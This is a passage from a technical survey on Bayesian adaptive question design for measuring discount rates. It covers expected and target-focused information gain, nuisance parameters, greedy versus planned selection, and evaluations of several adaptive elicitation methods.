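A questioner who treats γ as unknown but always picks the question expected to reduce total uncertainty the most may still spend the whole session learning about the reward. To avoid this, the questioner can score each candidate question by how much its answer should reveal about the discount rate alone.

### Expected information gain

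Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about a set of hypotheses with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

The unit of entropy is the bit. Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, and four have 2 bits. If one of two hypotheses has a probability of 2/3, the entropy is 0.918 bits. If one hypothesis is certain, the entropy is zero.

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, built on Claude Shannon's work to score experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge and not to reach a decision. The expected information gain (EIG) of a question is the entropy of the questioner's beliefs about all the parameters before the answer, minus the average entropy afterwards. This is the mutual information between the parameters and the answer, and because mutual information is symmetric, we can also calculate it from the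 answers:

EIG = H(answer) − average H(answer, given all parameters)

A good question therefore has an answer that the questioner can't predict but could if they knew the agent's parameters. If every candidate agent would answer by tossing a coin, the answer is as unpredictable as possible, but the expected information gain (EIG) is zero. A yes/no question can't have an EIG above 1 bit, so telling apart 64 equally likely discount rates takes at least six such questions.

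EIG gives a bit about any parameter the same credit. Sloman, Bharti and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Active Learning in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters*, separate the target parameter θ, here the discount rate, from the nuisance parameters ψ, here everything else that affects the answers. They first average the nuisance parameters out, using the questioner's current beliefs about ψ for agents with a given θ:

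p(answer | θ) = average over ψ of p(answer | θ, ψ)

The expected target information gain (ETIG) then uses these averaged probabilities:

ETIG = H(answer) − average H(answer, given θ)

*Bayesian adaptive design for neural recruitment curves* (2026) uses the same quantity under the name "focused EIG". Subtracting ETIG from EIG leaves the information that the answer should bring about the nuisance parameters once the target is known:

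EIG = ETIG + expected information about ψ, given θ

### Four agents and three questions

Suppose an agent can go to a concert tonight or take $100, which has a utility of 1. The concert has a utility of 1.5 for an agent with a strong preference for it and 0.7 for an agent with a weak preference. A patient agent weights utility a year away by 0.9, and an impatient agent weights it by 0.5. The questioner thinks all four combinations are equally likely. For now, utility is linear in money and the agents make no errors.

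| Agent | Concert tonight or $100 in a year | Concert tonight or $100 today | $100 today or $125 in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, strong preference | Concert | Concert | $125 |
| Patient, weak preference | $100 | $100 | $125 |
| Impatient, strong preference | Concert | Concert | $100 |
| Impatient, weak preference | Concert | $100 | $100 |

The two possible answers to the question in the first column have probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, so its EIG is 0.811 bits. An agent that takes the $100 must be patient, which leaves no uncertainty about patience. If the agent takes the concert, the probability that it is impatient rises to 2/3, and 0.918 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty remain. The expected remaining uncertainty is therefore 0.75 × 0.918 = 0.689 bits, and the ETIG is 1 − 0.689 = 0.311 bits.

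Say the agent takes the concert. Three agents remain, each with a probability of 1/3, and the questioner can choose a second question:

| Second question | EIG | ETIG about patience | Information about the preference, given patience |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question again | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same date: concert or $100, both today | 0.918 | 0.252 | 0.667 |
| Same good: $100 today or $125 in a year | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0 |

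All three remaining agents would take the concert again, so repeating the first question reveals nothing. The other two questions each divide the three agents into a pair and a single agent, and have the same EIG. The same-good question settles whether the agent is patient, while the same-date question mostly settles how much it likes concerts.

The same-date question reveals something about patience, even though neither option involves waiting, because the first answer linked the two traits. That answer ruled out an agent that is patient and has a weak preference, so an agent with a weak preference must be impatient. If the agent now takes the $100, the questioner knows that it is impatient. If it takes the concert again, a strong preference explains both choices, and the probability of impatience falls from 2/3 back to 1/2. This raises the uncertainty about patience from 0.918 bits to 1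 bit. A single answer can raise the uncertainty, but the average uncertainty across the possible answers is never higher than it was before the question.

With noisy agents, the same-date and same-good questions no longer tie on EIG, and the wrong one scores higher. If β = 10 and the agent has taken the concert once, the same-date question has an EIG of 0.78 bits and the same-good question has 0.50. A questioner who maximises EIG would choose the same-date question, because its gaps in value are larger and its answers more reliable. But the same-date question has an ETIG of only 0.10 bits, compared with 0.50 for the same-good question. Repeating the first question now yields 0.004 bits instead of none.

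The difference also appears outside choice problems. *A layered multiple importance sampling scheme for focused optimal Bayesian experimental design* (2019) includes a linear example in which a setting d between 0 and 1 trades learning about the target against learning about a nuisance parameter. EIG is highest at d = 1/2 and ETIG at d = 1.

### Unknown curvature spoils the same-good question

The same-good question works so well because the questioner knows how much utility the extra $25 adds. Suppose instead that utility is x^a, with x in hundreds of dollars, and that each agent has an even chance of a = 1 or a = 0.25, independent of its other traits. When a = 0.25, the $125 has a utility of only 1.06, which a patient agent discounts to 0.95 today. Because $100 now has a utility of 1, the patient agent takes it, just as an impatient one would.

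The question's ETIG then falls from 0.918 to 0.317 bits. Waiting still proves that the agent is patient, but taking the $100 raises the probability of impatience only from 0.67 to 0.80. The question's EIG is 0.650 bits, and the 0.333 bits not included in the ETIG are about the curvature. With a larger bonus, more of the patient agents would wait, but if the bonus were too large, impatient agents with linear utility would wait too.

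A lottery question like those Laury and her colleagues used avoids the problem, provided the agent maximises expected utility. If the choice is between a 50% chance of $100 today and a 60% chance of $100 in a year, all the patient agents and none of the impatient ones wait, whatever their curvature. The ETIG returns to 0.918 bits. If the questioner is unsure whether the agent distorts probabilities, ψ should include that distortion too, and the score will fall. ETIG penalises only the kinds of ambiguity the questioner has modelled.

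With continuous parameters, a computer estimates ETIG by sampling. It draws many combinations of parameters from the questioner's current beliefs and calculates the probability of each answer for each draw. Averaging these probabilities over all draws gives an answer's overall probability, and averaging over nuisance values at a fixed discount rate gives its probability at that rate. Few draws share exactly the same rate, so the study of neural recruitment curves gives more weight to draws whose target parameters have similar values. For one of their examples, Sloman and colleagues drew 10,000 parameter combinations and 100 nuisance values for each, which required about a million evaluations per candidate question.

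### After many answers

With enough data, a simpler calculation approximates ETIG. Fisher information measures how sharply the probabilities of the answers change when a parameter changes, and it adds up over independent answers. With one target and one nuisance parameter, it has three parts: A for the target, B for the nuisance parameter, and C for what they share. The information about the target that remains when the nuisance parameter is also unknown is

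A − C²/B

Even if A is large, A − C²/B is zero when a change in the nuisance parameter would alter the answers in the same way as a change in the target.

This happens with single-dated rewards. The agent with r = 0.51 and a = 1 is indifferent between $60 today and $100 in a year. If its log-odds depend on the ratio of the two values, with β known to be 2, one hundred answers to this question give A = 100 for r, which would imply a standard error of 0.10 if a were known. But raising r by 0.51 cancels the effect of raising a by 1, so C²/B is also 100. Other single-dated questions at which this agent is indifferent don't help, because they all have the same ratio of delay to log amount. A procedure that converges on indifference points therefore keeps adding raw information about r but no adjusted information. The same is true under the ordinary logit rule.

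Suppose the questioner adds enough gambles, all paid today, to double B. They don't change A or C, because they involve no delay. C²/B halves to 50, so the adjusted information about r rises from 0 to 50, and the standard error is 0.14.

Statisticians use this adjusted quantity in D_s-optimal design, which *Impact of the error structure on the design and analysis* (2021) credits to a 1974 paper by Atkinson and Cox. The review *Optimal experimental design* (2024) explains that a D-optimal design minimises the volume of the confidence region for all the parameters, and a D_s-optimal design does the same for a chosen subset of s parameters. With a single target, that means maximising A − C²/B. The entropy of a normal distribution links this criterion to ETIG. Once the questioner's beliefs about r are roughly normal, doubling the adjusted information removes half a bit of uncertainty.

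Ignoring the adjustment can make an experiment look far better than it is. *Task-Aware Identifiability* (2026) simulates a model in which one instrument measures the sum of the target and the nuisance parameter, and another measures the nuisance parameter plus α times the sine of the target. At α = 0.95, the adjusted information is less than half a percent of the raw information. In the largest samples, nominal 95% intervals based on the adjusted information contained the true value between 94.75% and 95.09% of the time.

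The adjustment also improves the choice of questions in a practical problem. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) infers human preferences between chatbot responses from the verdicts of language models, whose biases are the nuisance parameters. The study selected comparisons by either raw or adjusted information about human preferences, and analysed both sets of results with the same estimator. Across 17 judges and 15 budgets, adjusted selection lowered mean regret, a proxy for how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one, by 29.1%. The benefit tended to be larger where the target and nuisance parameters were more entangled. But the paper also shows that the unadjusted design can perform better if the description of the judges' biases contains errors.

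Fisher information has two weaknesses here. In a choice model, it depends on the parameters the questioner is trying to learn, so a design relies on a guess or, more commonly, an average over a prior. It is also a local measure. In Abbring and Daljord's three-state example, where γ = 0.34 and γ = 0.95 both fit, the information at each value can be high and the standard errors small, but the questioner still doesn't know which value is right. ETIG accounts for both values because it averages over the questioner's full range of beliefs.

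### When a good question misleads

That average can hide a bad result for a particular agent. A patient agent with a strong preference is certain to choose the concert when asked the first question, which lowers the questioner's probability that it is patient from 1/2 to 1/3. The questioner's belief becomes less accurate even though the agent answered truthfully and the questioner interpreted the answer as well as possible.

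Sloman and colleagues call this negative interference. They measure it by the expected change in the log probability of the true target value, and show that the change is the difference between two divergences:

change = D(true answers ‖ predicted answers) − D(true answers ‖ predicted answers given the true target)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts outcomes drawn from another. The first term measures how wrong the questioner's predictions are overall. The second measures how wrong they would be if the questioner knew the target but still averaged over the nuisance parameters. When the second term is larger, knowing that the agent is patient would make its answer more surprising, so the answer is evidence against patience.

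On the first question, the questioner gives the concert a probability of 3/4 overall and 1/2 if the agent is patient. For the patient agent with a strong preference, the divergences are therefore log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits and log₂ 2 = 1 bit, a change of −0.585 bits. For the other three agents, the gains are 1, 0.415 and 0.415 bits. The question's ETIG is the average over all four agents, 0.311 bits.

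The loss can be arbitrarily large. If the questioner thought beforehand that 90% of agents had a weak preference, this agent's choice would lower the questioner's probability that it is patient to 9%, a loss of 2.46 bits. At 99%, the probability would fall to 1% and the loss would be 5.66 bits. Sloman and colleagues prove a general version of this result: for any given number of later answers, some distribution of nuisance parameters causes a loss too large for those answers to recover.

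They also measured how often negative interference occurs in three simulated settings. For each setting, they drew 10,000 parameter sets from the learner's prior, so the learner's model was correct and its beliefs were right on average.

- In a linear regression with one target coefficient and three nuisance coefficients, 42% of the draws led to negative interference.
- In a model of a user's preferences, where the target was a stable preference and the nuisance parameter described how accurately the user perceived the options, the figure was 25%.
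- In Gaussian process regression, which fits a flexible curve to data, it was 58%.

The first two figures apply to the question with the highest ETIG, so the learner was making the best choice it could, one question at a time. The regression was a hard case because the available designs gave values near 10 to the nuisance variables and near zero to the target variable. The third figure comes from two fixed measurement points instead of the best question, and Sloman and colleagues warn that simulation error is probably larger there. The percentages show that negative interference can be common even without a mistake in the model, but they don't show how often a discounting experiment would mislead, because none of the settings involves delayed rewards.

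### Asking about the target or about the nuisance parameters

The second question in the four-agent example can correct the questioner's belief about the target by revealing information about a nuisance parameter. If the questioner asks the patient agent with a strong preference to choose between the concert and $100 today, it takes the concert, and the questioner's probability that it is patient returns from 1/3 to 1/2. Sloman and colleagues prove that when negative interference occurs, moving beliefs about the nuisance parameters closer to the truth lowers a lower bound on the second divergence. The proof doesn't show that the divergence itself falls, but in their simulations negative interference was generally milder when the learner had given the true nuisance values a higher probability.

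They describe the result as a dilemma for the questioner, who must use a limited number of questions to learn about either the target or the nuisance parameters. For example, in their preference model, the probability of a "yes" is 1/(1 + e^(ψx − θ)), where x is the setting the questioner controls. At x = 0, the nuisance parameter ψ has no effect and ETIG is highest. When x is far from zero, ψ largely determines the answer and the expected information about ψ is highest. A questioner who always maximises ETIG may therefore learn nothing about ψ, and negative interference can then worsen as the data accumulate.

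Sloman and colleagues suggest alternating between the two objectives according to a principled criterion, but don't specify one. Maximising the information about ψ alone would waste questions, because many nuisance parameters don't affect how to interpret the answers about patience. Asking whether the agent prefers jazz or rock could bring a full bit of EIG, but the answer won't help with the discount rate unless it also helps predict how the agent chooses between dated options.

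A nuisance question is worth asking when its answer changes how to interpret earlier or later answers about the target. The ETIG of a whole sequence of questions already includes this benefit, so in principle a questioner who plans the entire session needs only one objective. The dilemma arises from scoring questions one at a time. Planning does not guarantee a good result for every agent, because the ETIG of a sequence is an average over the questioner's own beliefs. A questioner who worries that their prior is badly wrong has a separate reason to check the nuisance parameters early.

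### Where choosing one question at a time fails

Before the questioner has any data, preference and patience are independent, so the same-date question, which measures only preference, has an ETIG of zero. Yet together with the first question it reveals 0.5 bits about patience, compared with 0.311 for the first question alone. This is because the same-date question shows how strong the agent's preference is. If the preference is weak, the first question settles whether the agent is patient, and if it is strong, the first question is useless. Greedy selection always picks the question with the highest immediate score, so it doesn't count the same-date question's value in interpreting the first.

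Suppose the questioner can offer only the concert tonight against a sum of money, paid either today or in a year, and knows that utility is linear. The questioner then can't ask the same-good question. Greedy selection starts with a delayed payment such as $100, because no other offer has an ETIG above 0.311. Whichever question it picks next, the two questions together reveal 0.5 bits on average.

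A questioner who plans ahead first asks the agent to choose between the concert and $100 today. The answer reveals nothing about patience, but it shows which delayed payment to offer next. An agent with a weak preference for the concert should be offered $100 in a year, and one with a strong preference $200 in a year. In either case, a patient agent accepts and an impatient one refuses, so the two questions together reveal the full 1 bit. Greedy questioning does only slightly worse here, needing an average of 2.25 questions instead of 2 to determine whether the agent is patient. The gap would be larger if the session had to end after two questions.

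Greedy selection is only guaranteed to do well when information has diminishing returns. In *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, Krause and Guestrin (2012) call a score submodular if adding an observation to a small set raises the score at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. If the score is submodular and never falls as observations are added, a greedily chosen set achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score for a set of its size. They show that information gain meets this condition when the observations are independent given the quantity of interest.

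Answers to different questions are usually independent given *all* of the agent's parameters, because only noise remains, so the guarantee covers EIG for a fixed set of questions. It does not cover ETIG, because answers that depend on the same unknown preference are still related given only the discount rate.

Krause and Guestrin give an extreme example in which the target records whether two fair coins differ. Looking at either coin alone reveals nothing about the target, but looking at both reveals it completely. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026) gives a less extreme example with continuous quantities, where the target is the sum of two independent observations and some noise, each with variance 1. The second observation is worth 0.29 bits by itself and 0.50 bits once the first is known. The paper also notes that a later version of the greedy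 guarantee, for questioners who adapt to each answer, fails for the same reason.

Greedy selection can fail in sequential environments too. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) compares ways of choosing actions to tell apart possible hidden structures of an environment, in problems where no first action reveals anything. Greedy selection succeeded in two of four environments, while a search over complete action sequences succeeded in all four. In one environment, a rotating maze, the actions always tied under greedy selection, so whether it succeeded depended on the order in which the program listed them.

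If every available question has an ETIG close to zero, the menu may be unable to identify the discount rate, as when r/a is already known and only single-dated rewards remain. The questions may also be informative only in combination. Scoring pairs of questions can reveal this second case, although some questions are informative only in groups of three or more.

### Looking ahead and learning a policy

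The full solution is to plan backwards from the last question. The value of the questioner's current beliefs is the best total, over the available questions, of the information expected now and the value of the beliefs that the answer will lead to:

V(beliefs now) = max over questions of [immediate information + average V(beliefs after the answer)]

In the last round, this reduces to choosing the question with the highest immediate score. In earlier rounds, a question that reveals nothing by itself can have the highest value because it makes later questions more informative. The number of cases makes planning ahead difficult. With 20 candidate questions and yes/no answers, planning five questions ahead involves about 100 million combinations of questions and answers, and a realistic menu of amounts and delays would give far more than 20 candidates.

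*Information-theoretic receding-horizon active learning of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2026) approximates this calculation by planning a short, fixed sequence of actions, carrying out only the first, updating beliefs from the result, and planning again. This takes much less computation, but a fixed sequence doesn't account for how an answer could change the next question. In the concert example, the same-date question is valuable because its answer affects which question to ask next. No fixed pair of the available offers reveals more than 0.5 bits about patience, so comparing fixed pairs would show no advantage in starting with the same-date question. The planner would have to compare plans in which the second question depends on the first answer.

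Another approach is to plan before the session. *Deep Adaptive Design* (2021) trains a neural network on simulated experiments to choose the next question from the questions and answers so far. Training rewards the information gained over the whole sequence, so the network can learn to ask questions whose answers make later questions more informative. During the real session, it chooses each question almost at once. One of its tests was a series of 20 choices between an amount today and £100 after a delay. Because the network learns from simulated agents, it can't respond well to an agent that was very unlikely in the simulations. *Step-DAD* (2025) reduces this problem by training the network further during the session, using the agent's answers so far.

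A policy trained to gain information over a whole sequence can still learn mostly about the agent's taste in concerts rather than its discount rate. *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments* (2026) therefore trains its policies to gain information about the target parameters alone. In each simulated experiment, it compares how well the true target value and alternative values explain the history, after averaging over the nuisance parameters for each value. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) trains language models to choose experiments and lets the designer set how many future steps count towards the reward, though counting only one step rewards greedy selection again.

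## Adaptive elicitation methods and how well they recover the discount rate

Several research groups have built questionnaires that use question scores to choose each question as the respondent answers. The fastest estimate a discount rate within a minute or two. Most of these questionnaires assume that utility is linear in money, so their estimate is the discount rate that would lead a person with linear utility to give the same answers.

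### The loop and its computing cost

An adaptive method starts with a probability for every combination of parameters it allows. It scores each candidate question, asks the one with the highest score, and applies Bayes' rule to the answer. The updated probabilities become the prior for the next round. In *Estimating Time Preferences from Budget Set Choices Using Optimal Adaptive Design*, Imai and Camerer (2016) say the designer has to supply the possible questions, the hypotheses about the agent, a prior over those hypotheses, and a criterion for scoring questions. The designer also needs a stopping rule, such as a fixed number of questions or a probability that one hypothesis has to reach.

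Scoring takes little computation when answers are yes/no and there are two parameters. A grid with 100 values of k and 50 of β has 5,000 combinations, so 2,000 candidate offers require 10 million answer probabilities. A computer can calculate these before the session and only has to reweight them after each answer. Adding 20 values of the curvature exponent a raises the number to 200 million, and a fourth parameter with 20 values raises it to 4 billion.

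When the grid gets too large, the computer has to sample, which can require one simulation inside another. Expected information gain (EIG) compares an answer's probability for one agent with its average probability across all the agents the questioner considers possible. In general, each simulated answer needs a second simulation to estimate that average. One set of draws is enough for a single yes/no question, which has only two possible answers, but 20 such questions have more than a million possible sequences of answers, each with its own average.

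*Deep Adaptive Design*, which trains a neural network before the session to choose the questions, uses a cheaper approximation. The training program simulates one agent's answers to the whole session, then draws L other agents from the prior and calculates

log₂ [p(answers | true agent) / average p(answers | agent)]

The average covers the true agent and the L others. The expected value of this score never exceeds the true information gain and approaches it as L grows. Leaving the true agent out of the average gives an upper bound, so the true information gain lies between the expected values of the two versions.

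The score can't exceed log₂(L + 1), because the true agent's own probability is part of the average. With L = 500, the setting for the discounting network, this ceiling is 9 bits. In *TESTBED*, Kerrigan, Hedman and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the ceiling in a different task, where the network has to locate hidden signal sources, and found that setting L too low did much more harm than setting it too high. After three hours of training, networks gained 18.1 bits with L = 256 and 21.1 bits with L = 4,096. Raising L to 16,384 made no measurable difference, although the program then completed only half as many training steps.

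### Three standards of success

Researchers judge these methods in three ways. They test *parameter recovery* by simulating the answers of agents whose parameters they have chosen, then checking whether the method returns those values. They test *test–retest reliability* by having real people go through the procedure twice and checking whether the two estimates agree. They test *prediction of new choices* by checking whether the estimates predict answers that the method did not use.

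A method can do well on all three and still give the wrong discount rate. The earlier agents A (a = 1, r = 0.51) and B (a = 0.5, r = 0.26) rank all single-dated rewards the same way, so a method that uses only questions about such rewards and assumes linear utility will estimate a rate of 0.51 for both. That method will still pass a recovery test if all the simulated agents have linear utility, pass a retest if B gives the same answers next month, and predict every choice B makes between single-dated rewards.

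The researcher can expose the error only by varying something the method assumes. In a recovery test that includes agents like B, the estimates of r would be about twice the true value. A prediction test could offer $100 today against $50 today and $50 in a year. The estimate of 0.51 with linear utility predicts that B will take the $100, but B takes the split.

### DEEP and the prediction of new choices

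*Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences*, by Toubia, Johnson and colleagues, introduces DEEP, a method for measuring attitudes to both risk and delay. Its questions about delay offer a choice between two payments on different dates. DEEP uses the answers to estimate a discount rate r and a present-bias factor b, in a model where an immediate payment x is worth x and the same payment after a delay t is worth b × x × e^(−rt). A logit rule allows for errors in respondents' choices.

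DEEP selects the question that should add the most information given the respondent's earlier answers. It treats the parameters as continuous rather than restricting them to a grid. To avoid delays, Toubia and colleagues generate a table of all possible paths through the questionnaire in advance, and the program looks up the next question. The table stays manageable for short questionnaires, but it grows quickly, from 1,023 entries for ten yes/no questions to over a million for twenty.

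DEEP estimates everyone's parameters together, combining each person's own answers with the group average. The data determine how much weight the group average gets. This helps when each person answers only a few questions, because it reduces the effect of a careless answer. It can't correct an error that everyone shares, so if most respondents have curved utility, the group's estimated average discount rate will be wrong too.

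An online experiment compared DEEP with a standard list of choices adapted from a study of Vietnamese villagers. Both methods predicted new choices about delay equally well, but DEEP took significantly less time, about three minutes on average. For risk, DEEP took about as long as the standard method and predicted significantly better how much people would pay for new gambles. As agent B illustrates, the delay result doesn't show that the estimate of r is right.

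DEEP assumes linear utility when it estimates time preferences, although it estimates a curvature exponent, probability distortion and loss aversion from its questions about risk. Toubia and colleagues note that one could estimate risk and time preferences jointly, with the same utility function for both, but they kept the two separate to make the comparison with the older method cleaner. A joint version would be an adaptive form of the Danish team's joint elicitation and would share its doubtful reliance on gambles.

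### Adaptive time budgets

Imai and Camerer applied the loop to convex time budgets, in which respondents divide money between two dates. Each budget specifies the two dates, the rate at which the respondent can trade money between them, and the total on offer. In almost all earlier experiments with this format, researchers fixed the budgets beforehand, but Imai and Camerer's algorithm picks each one based on the respondent's previous allocations.

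It scores questions by a criterion called EC² (equivalence class edge cutting), which Daniel Golovin and colleagues introduced in 2010. When answers contain no errors, the criterion works as follows. A line joins every two hypotheses that the questioner wants to tell apart, and its weight is the product of their probabilities. An answer that rules out a hypothesis removes all of its lines. The best question removes the most weight on average.

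The designer can direct the questions toward the discount rate by choosing which hypotheses to connect. In the earlier concert example, three agents remained after the first answer, each with a probability of 1/3: a patient one with a strong preference for the concert, and two impatient ones with strong and weak preferences. If lines connect all three, the same-date and same-good questions each remove an expected weight of 0.26, so they tie, as they did under EIG. If lines connect only agents that differ in patience, the same-good question removes 0.22 and the same-date question 0.15. The same-good question, which settles patience, then scores higher, as it did under ETIG.

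Greedy selection by EC² also has a proven limit on how many more questions it might need than the best possible sequence. Finding that sequence is computationally hard, and many shortcuts have no such limit.

Imai and Camerer first tested whether the method could recover the known parameters of simulated respondents. They then ran an online experiment with 20 questions per person. The estimates were close to typical values from earlier studies and much more precise than those from unoptimised question sequences, especially in the middle of the session. For real respondents, greater precision means that the answers narrowed the range of parameters the model allows, but that range may not contain the true values.

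Time budgets can reveal utility curvature if the designer's hypotheses include several values of the curvature parameter a and respondents split their money between dates. Many respondents put everything on one date instead. Imai and Camerer argue that when this happens often, tilting the budgets more aggressively provides more information. Their algorithm tilted them this way, and respondents often jumped from one end of the budget to the other between questions.

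Those jumps locate the exchange rate at which a person switches, but they don't separate discounting from curvature. Suppose an agent whose a is at least 1 can have m dollars today, P × m dollars later, or any mixture of the two. It never gains by splitting, and it switches from taking everything today to taking everything later when P = D^(−1/a). As with single-dated rewards, the answer depends only on a combination of D and a. An algorithm that searches for the switching point will measure that combination increasingly precisely, but not D or a separately.

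Adaptive questions also give respondents a reason to be dishonest if the experimenter pays out one of their choices. Someone who realises that impatient answers bring more generous offers for waiting could pretend to be impatient at first, which would make the estimated discount rate too high. Imai and Camerer think this is unlikely and report several kinds of evidence against it.

### Repeating the measurement

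*Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting* (Ahn, Gu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether an adaptive method gives the same estimate when repeated. Each question offered a hypothetical amount now or $800 later. The algorithm chose the immediate amount and the delay that maximised expected information gain (EIG) about the hyperbolic parameter k and choice sensitivity β. The model made value linear in money, which fixes a at 1.

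The comparison method was a staircase, a common procedure that adjusts the immediate amount after each choice. It starts with $400 now or $800 after a given delay. If the respondent takes the $400, the immediate offer drops to $200, and if they choose to wait, it rises to $600. Each later adjustment is half the previous one, down to $12.50. Six choices at each of seven delays, from one week to ten years, make 42 questions.

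Fifty-eight students visited the laboratory twice, about a month apart, and completed two adaptive and two staircase sessions on each visit. Thirty-five patients in treatment for addiction completed the same four sessions in one visit. Another 808 people completed two adaptive sessions of 20 questions online, back to back. Reliability here is the concordance correlation between two estimates of ln k, which equals 1 only if the estimates are identical.

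| Group | Same-day reliability: adaptive | Same-day reliability: staircase | Uncertainty in ln k: adaptive | Uncertainty in ln k: staircase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first visit | 0.961 | 0.903 | 0.122 | 0.413 |
| Students, second visit | 0.982 | 0.946 | 0.098 | 0.537 |
| Patients | 0.973 | 0.892 | 0.073 | 0.371 |
| Online | 0.965 | – | 0.339 | – |

The adaptive method reached a reliability of 0.9 after six or seven questions with the students and after eleven with the other groups. On the students' second visit, the staircase needed 39 questions to reach the same reliability. The uncertainty in the table is the average standard deviation of the method's posterior distribution for one person's ln k. At 0.122, a 95% interval for k extends a factor of 1.27 above and below the estimate, while at 0.413 the factor is 2.2.

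The online group shows why reliability and precision need separate figures. Its reliability was as high as the students', but the error factor for a single person was 1.9. This can happen if discount rates differ enough between people. If ln k had a standard deviation of 1.8 across the group, individual errors of that size would barely lower the correlation.

Some features of the study probably inflate these numbers. The main results exclude 71 of the 808 online participants because their answers left unusually high uncertainty. People retested on the same day may also remember their earlier answers, and the adaptive method starts from the same prior each time, so a consistent respondent will see many of the same questions again. For the students, whose visits were a month apart, the adaptive method reached a reliability of about 0.8 within ten questions, while the staircase mostly stayed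 below that level.

The adaptive method separated the discount rate k from choice sensitivity β better than the staircase. Among the students, the correlation between estimates of k and noise (1/β) was at least 0.47 with the staircase and at most 0.25 with the adaptive method. Estimates of β were much less repeatable than estimates of k, and Ahn and colleagues have no satisfying explanation for this. The phenotyping study described earlier found β and k about equally stable, so the instability may come from the questions rather than the people.

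Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows anyone's true discount rate, but they trust the adaptive estimates more, partly because Bayesian estimates converge on the truth as data accumulate. That holds only if the model is right. For example, a hyperbolic agent with a = 0.5 and k = 0.01 per day finds $800 in 30 days as good as $473 now, and $800 in 180 days as good as $102 now. A model that assumes linear utility fits the first choice with k = 0.023 and the second with k = 0.038. With more questions, its estimate would settle somewhere between these values, depending on the delays the algorithm selects, rather than at the true value of 0.01.

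High reliability does not rule out this error. In many cases the algorithm quickly moved to a small region of amounts and delays, often the same one in every session, so for this agent it would produce much the same wrong estimate each time.

Comparing different kinds of question is a harder test than repeating one kind. Among the students, adaptive and staircase estimates of the discount rate had correlations between 0.73 and 0.90, but both methods ask about single-dated rewards and assume linear utility. Imai and Camerer report that in Andreoni and Sprenger's experiment, discount rates from time budgets and from a combination of dated choices and gambles had a correlation of only 0.42. The low correlation could come from the formats' different treatments of utility, from noise, or from people handling the formats differently.

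### Learning how to ask

Unlike these greedy methods, the network in *Deep Adaptive Design* is optimized for the whole session. In the paper's discounting test, the network chooses both R and D for each of 20 questions of the form "£R today, or £100 in D days?" The unknowns are k and a noise parameter, measured in pounds, that determines how often the agent picks the offer it values less. Value is again linear in money.

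*Step-DAD* uses the same discounting model. After the tenth question, the program works out which agents fit the answers so far and trains the network on those agents for another 1,000 steps, 1% of the original training. The remaining questions therefore suit the person answering. The table gives lower bounds on the expected information from 20 questions, converted to bits.

| How the questions are chosen | Information about k and noise |
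|---|---|
| Questionnaire written by hand (Kirby) | 2.7 |
| At random | 3.2 |
| Fixed set, optimised in advance | 3.6 |
| Adjusting-amount rule (Frye and colleagues) | 5.0 |
| Greedy Bayesian selection (Badapted) | 6.4 |
| Network trained in advance, as first published | 7.2 |
| Same kind of network, retrained for the later comparison | 6.9 |
| Network updated after question 10 | 9.7 |

Adapting to the answers matters more here than planning ahead. Greedy selection gains 2.8 bits over the best fixed set, and the original network adds another 0.8. Retraining changed the network's score by 0.3 bits, so part of its lead over greedy selection may depend on the details of training. The network chose all 20 questions in 0.09 seconds and the greedy program took 25 seconds, but few respondents would mind waiting about a second between questions.

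The updated network's figure of 9.7 bits comes from only 16 simulated sessions, compared with 2,048 for the network without updates, though the reported error is small. Updating helps more in longer sessions. When *Step-DAD* extended the test to 40 questions, a network trained for 20 could gather about 3 bits after the tenth question, while one updated after questions 5 and 10 gathered at least 6.6. In the signal-source task, useful improvements took about a minute of updating, a noticeable pause in a questionnaire.

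All these figures are information gains from simulated people who follow the model exactly. They are related to parameter recovery but don't directly measure how far the estimates of k were from the true values. The simulated people also make few errors. About two-thirds have a noise parameter of £2 or less, and at £2 a simulated person picks the better of two offers that differ by £5 in value 98% of the time. Respondents who make more errors would provide less information.

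The totals also combine information about k with information about noise. If two methods each gain 7 bits, but one gains 3 bits more about k, its final uncertainty about ln k will be about eight times smaller. Both papers hold a fixed, so none of the information is about curvature. The network's questions soon cluster around indifference points, which under exponential discounting determine only r/a.

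### Comparing methods on equal terms

Kerrigan and colleagues built an open-source toolkit for running different design methods on the same problems. They compared recent methods on eight tasks, giving each method 12 hours of training on identical hardware and, where possible, the same network architecture. No method was best on every task. A well-tuned fixed set of questions did surprisingly well on several popular tasks, which suggests that those tasks can't be used to distinguish good adaptive methods from mediocre ones.

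Small details of the network mattered as much as the choice of method. The original network in *Deep Adaptive Design* did not take the number of questions already asked as an input. Adding that input raised its score on the signal-source task from 17.4 to 22.3 bits. This helps because a question that prepares for later ones is worth asking early in a session but not at the end.

The toolkit also measures how accurately another network can predict the true parameters from a completed session. This measure did not always rank methods in the same order as information gain. In a drug-dosing task, for example, a method trained for a different objective predicted the parameters better than one trained to minimise the prediction error. When the goal is to estimate a discount rate, the error in ln k is therefore worth reporting alongside the information gain in bits.

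| Method | What the evidence establishes | Treatment of utility curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Toubia and colleagues | Prediction of new choices | Fixed as linear for delays; estimated separately for gambles |
| Imai and Camerer | Recovery of simulated parameters; precision with real people | Question format can reveal it if people split payments |
| Ahn and colleagues | Test–retest reliability; precision with real people | Fixed as linear |
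| *Deep Adaptive Design* | Information gain in simulation | Fixed as linear |
| *Step-DAD* | Information gain in simulation | Fixed as linear |
| Kerrigan and colleagues | Information gain and prediction of parameters in simulation | Depends on the task the user specifies |

### Putting curvature into the loop

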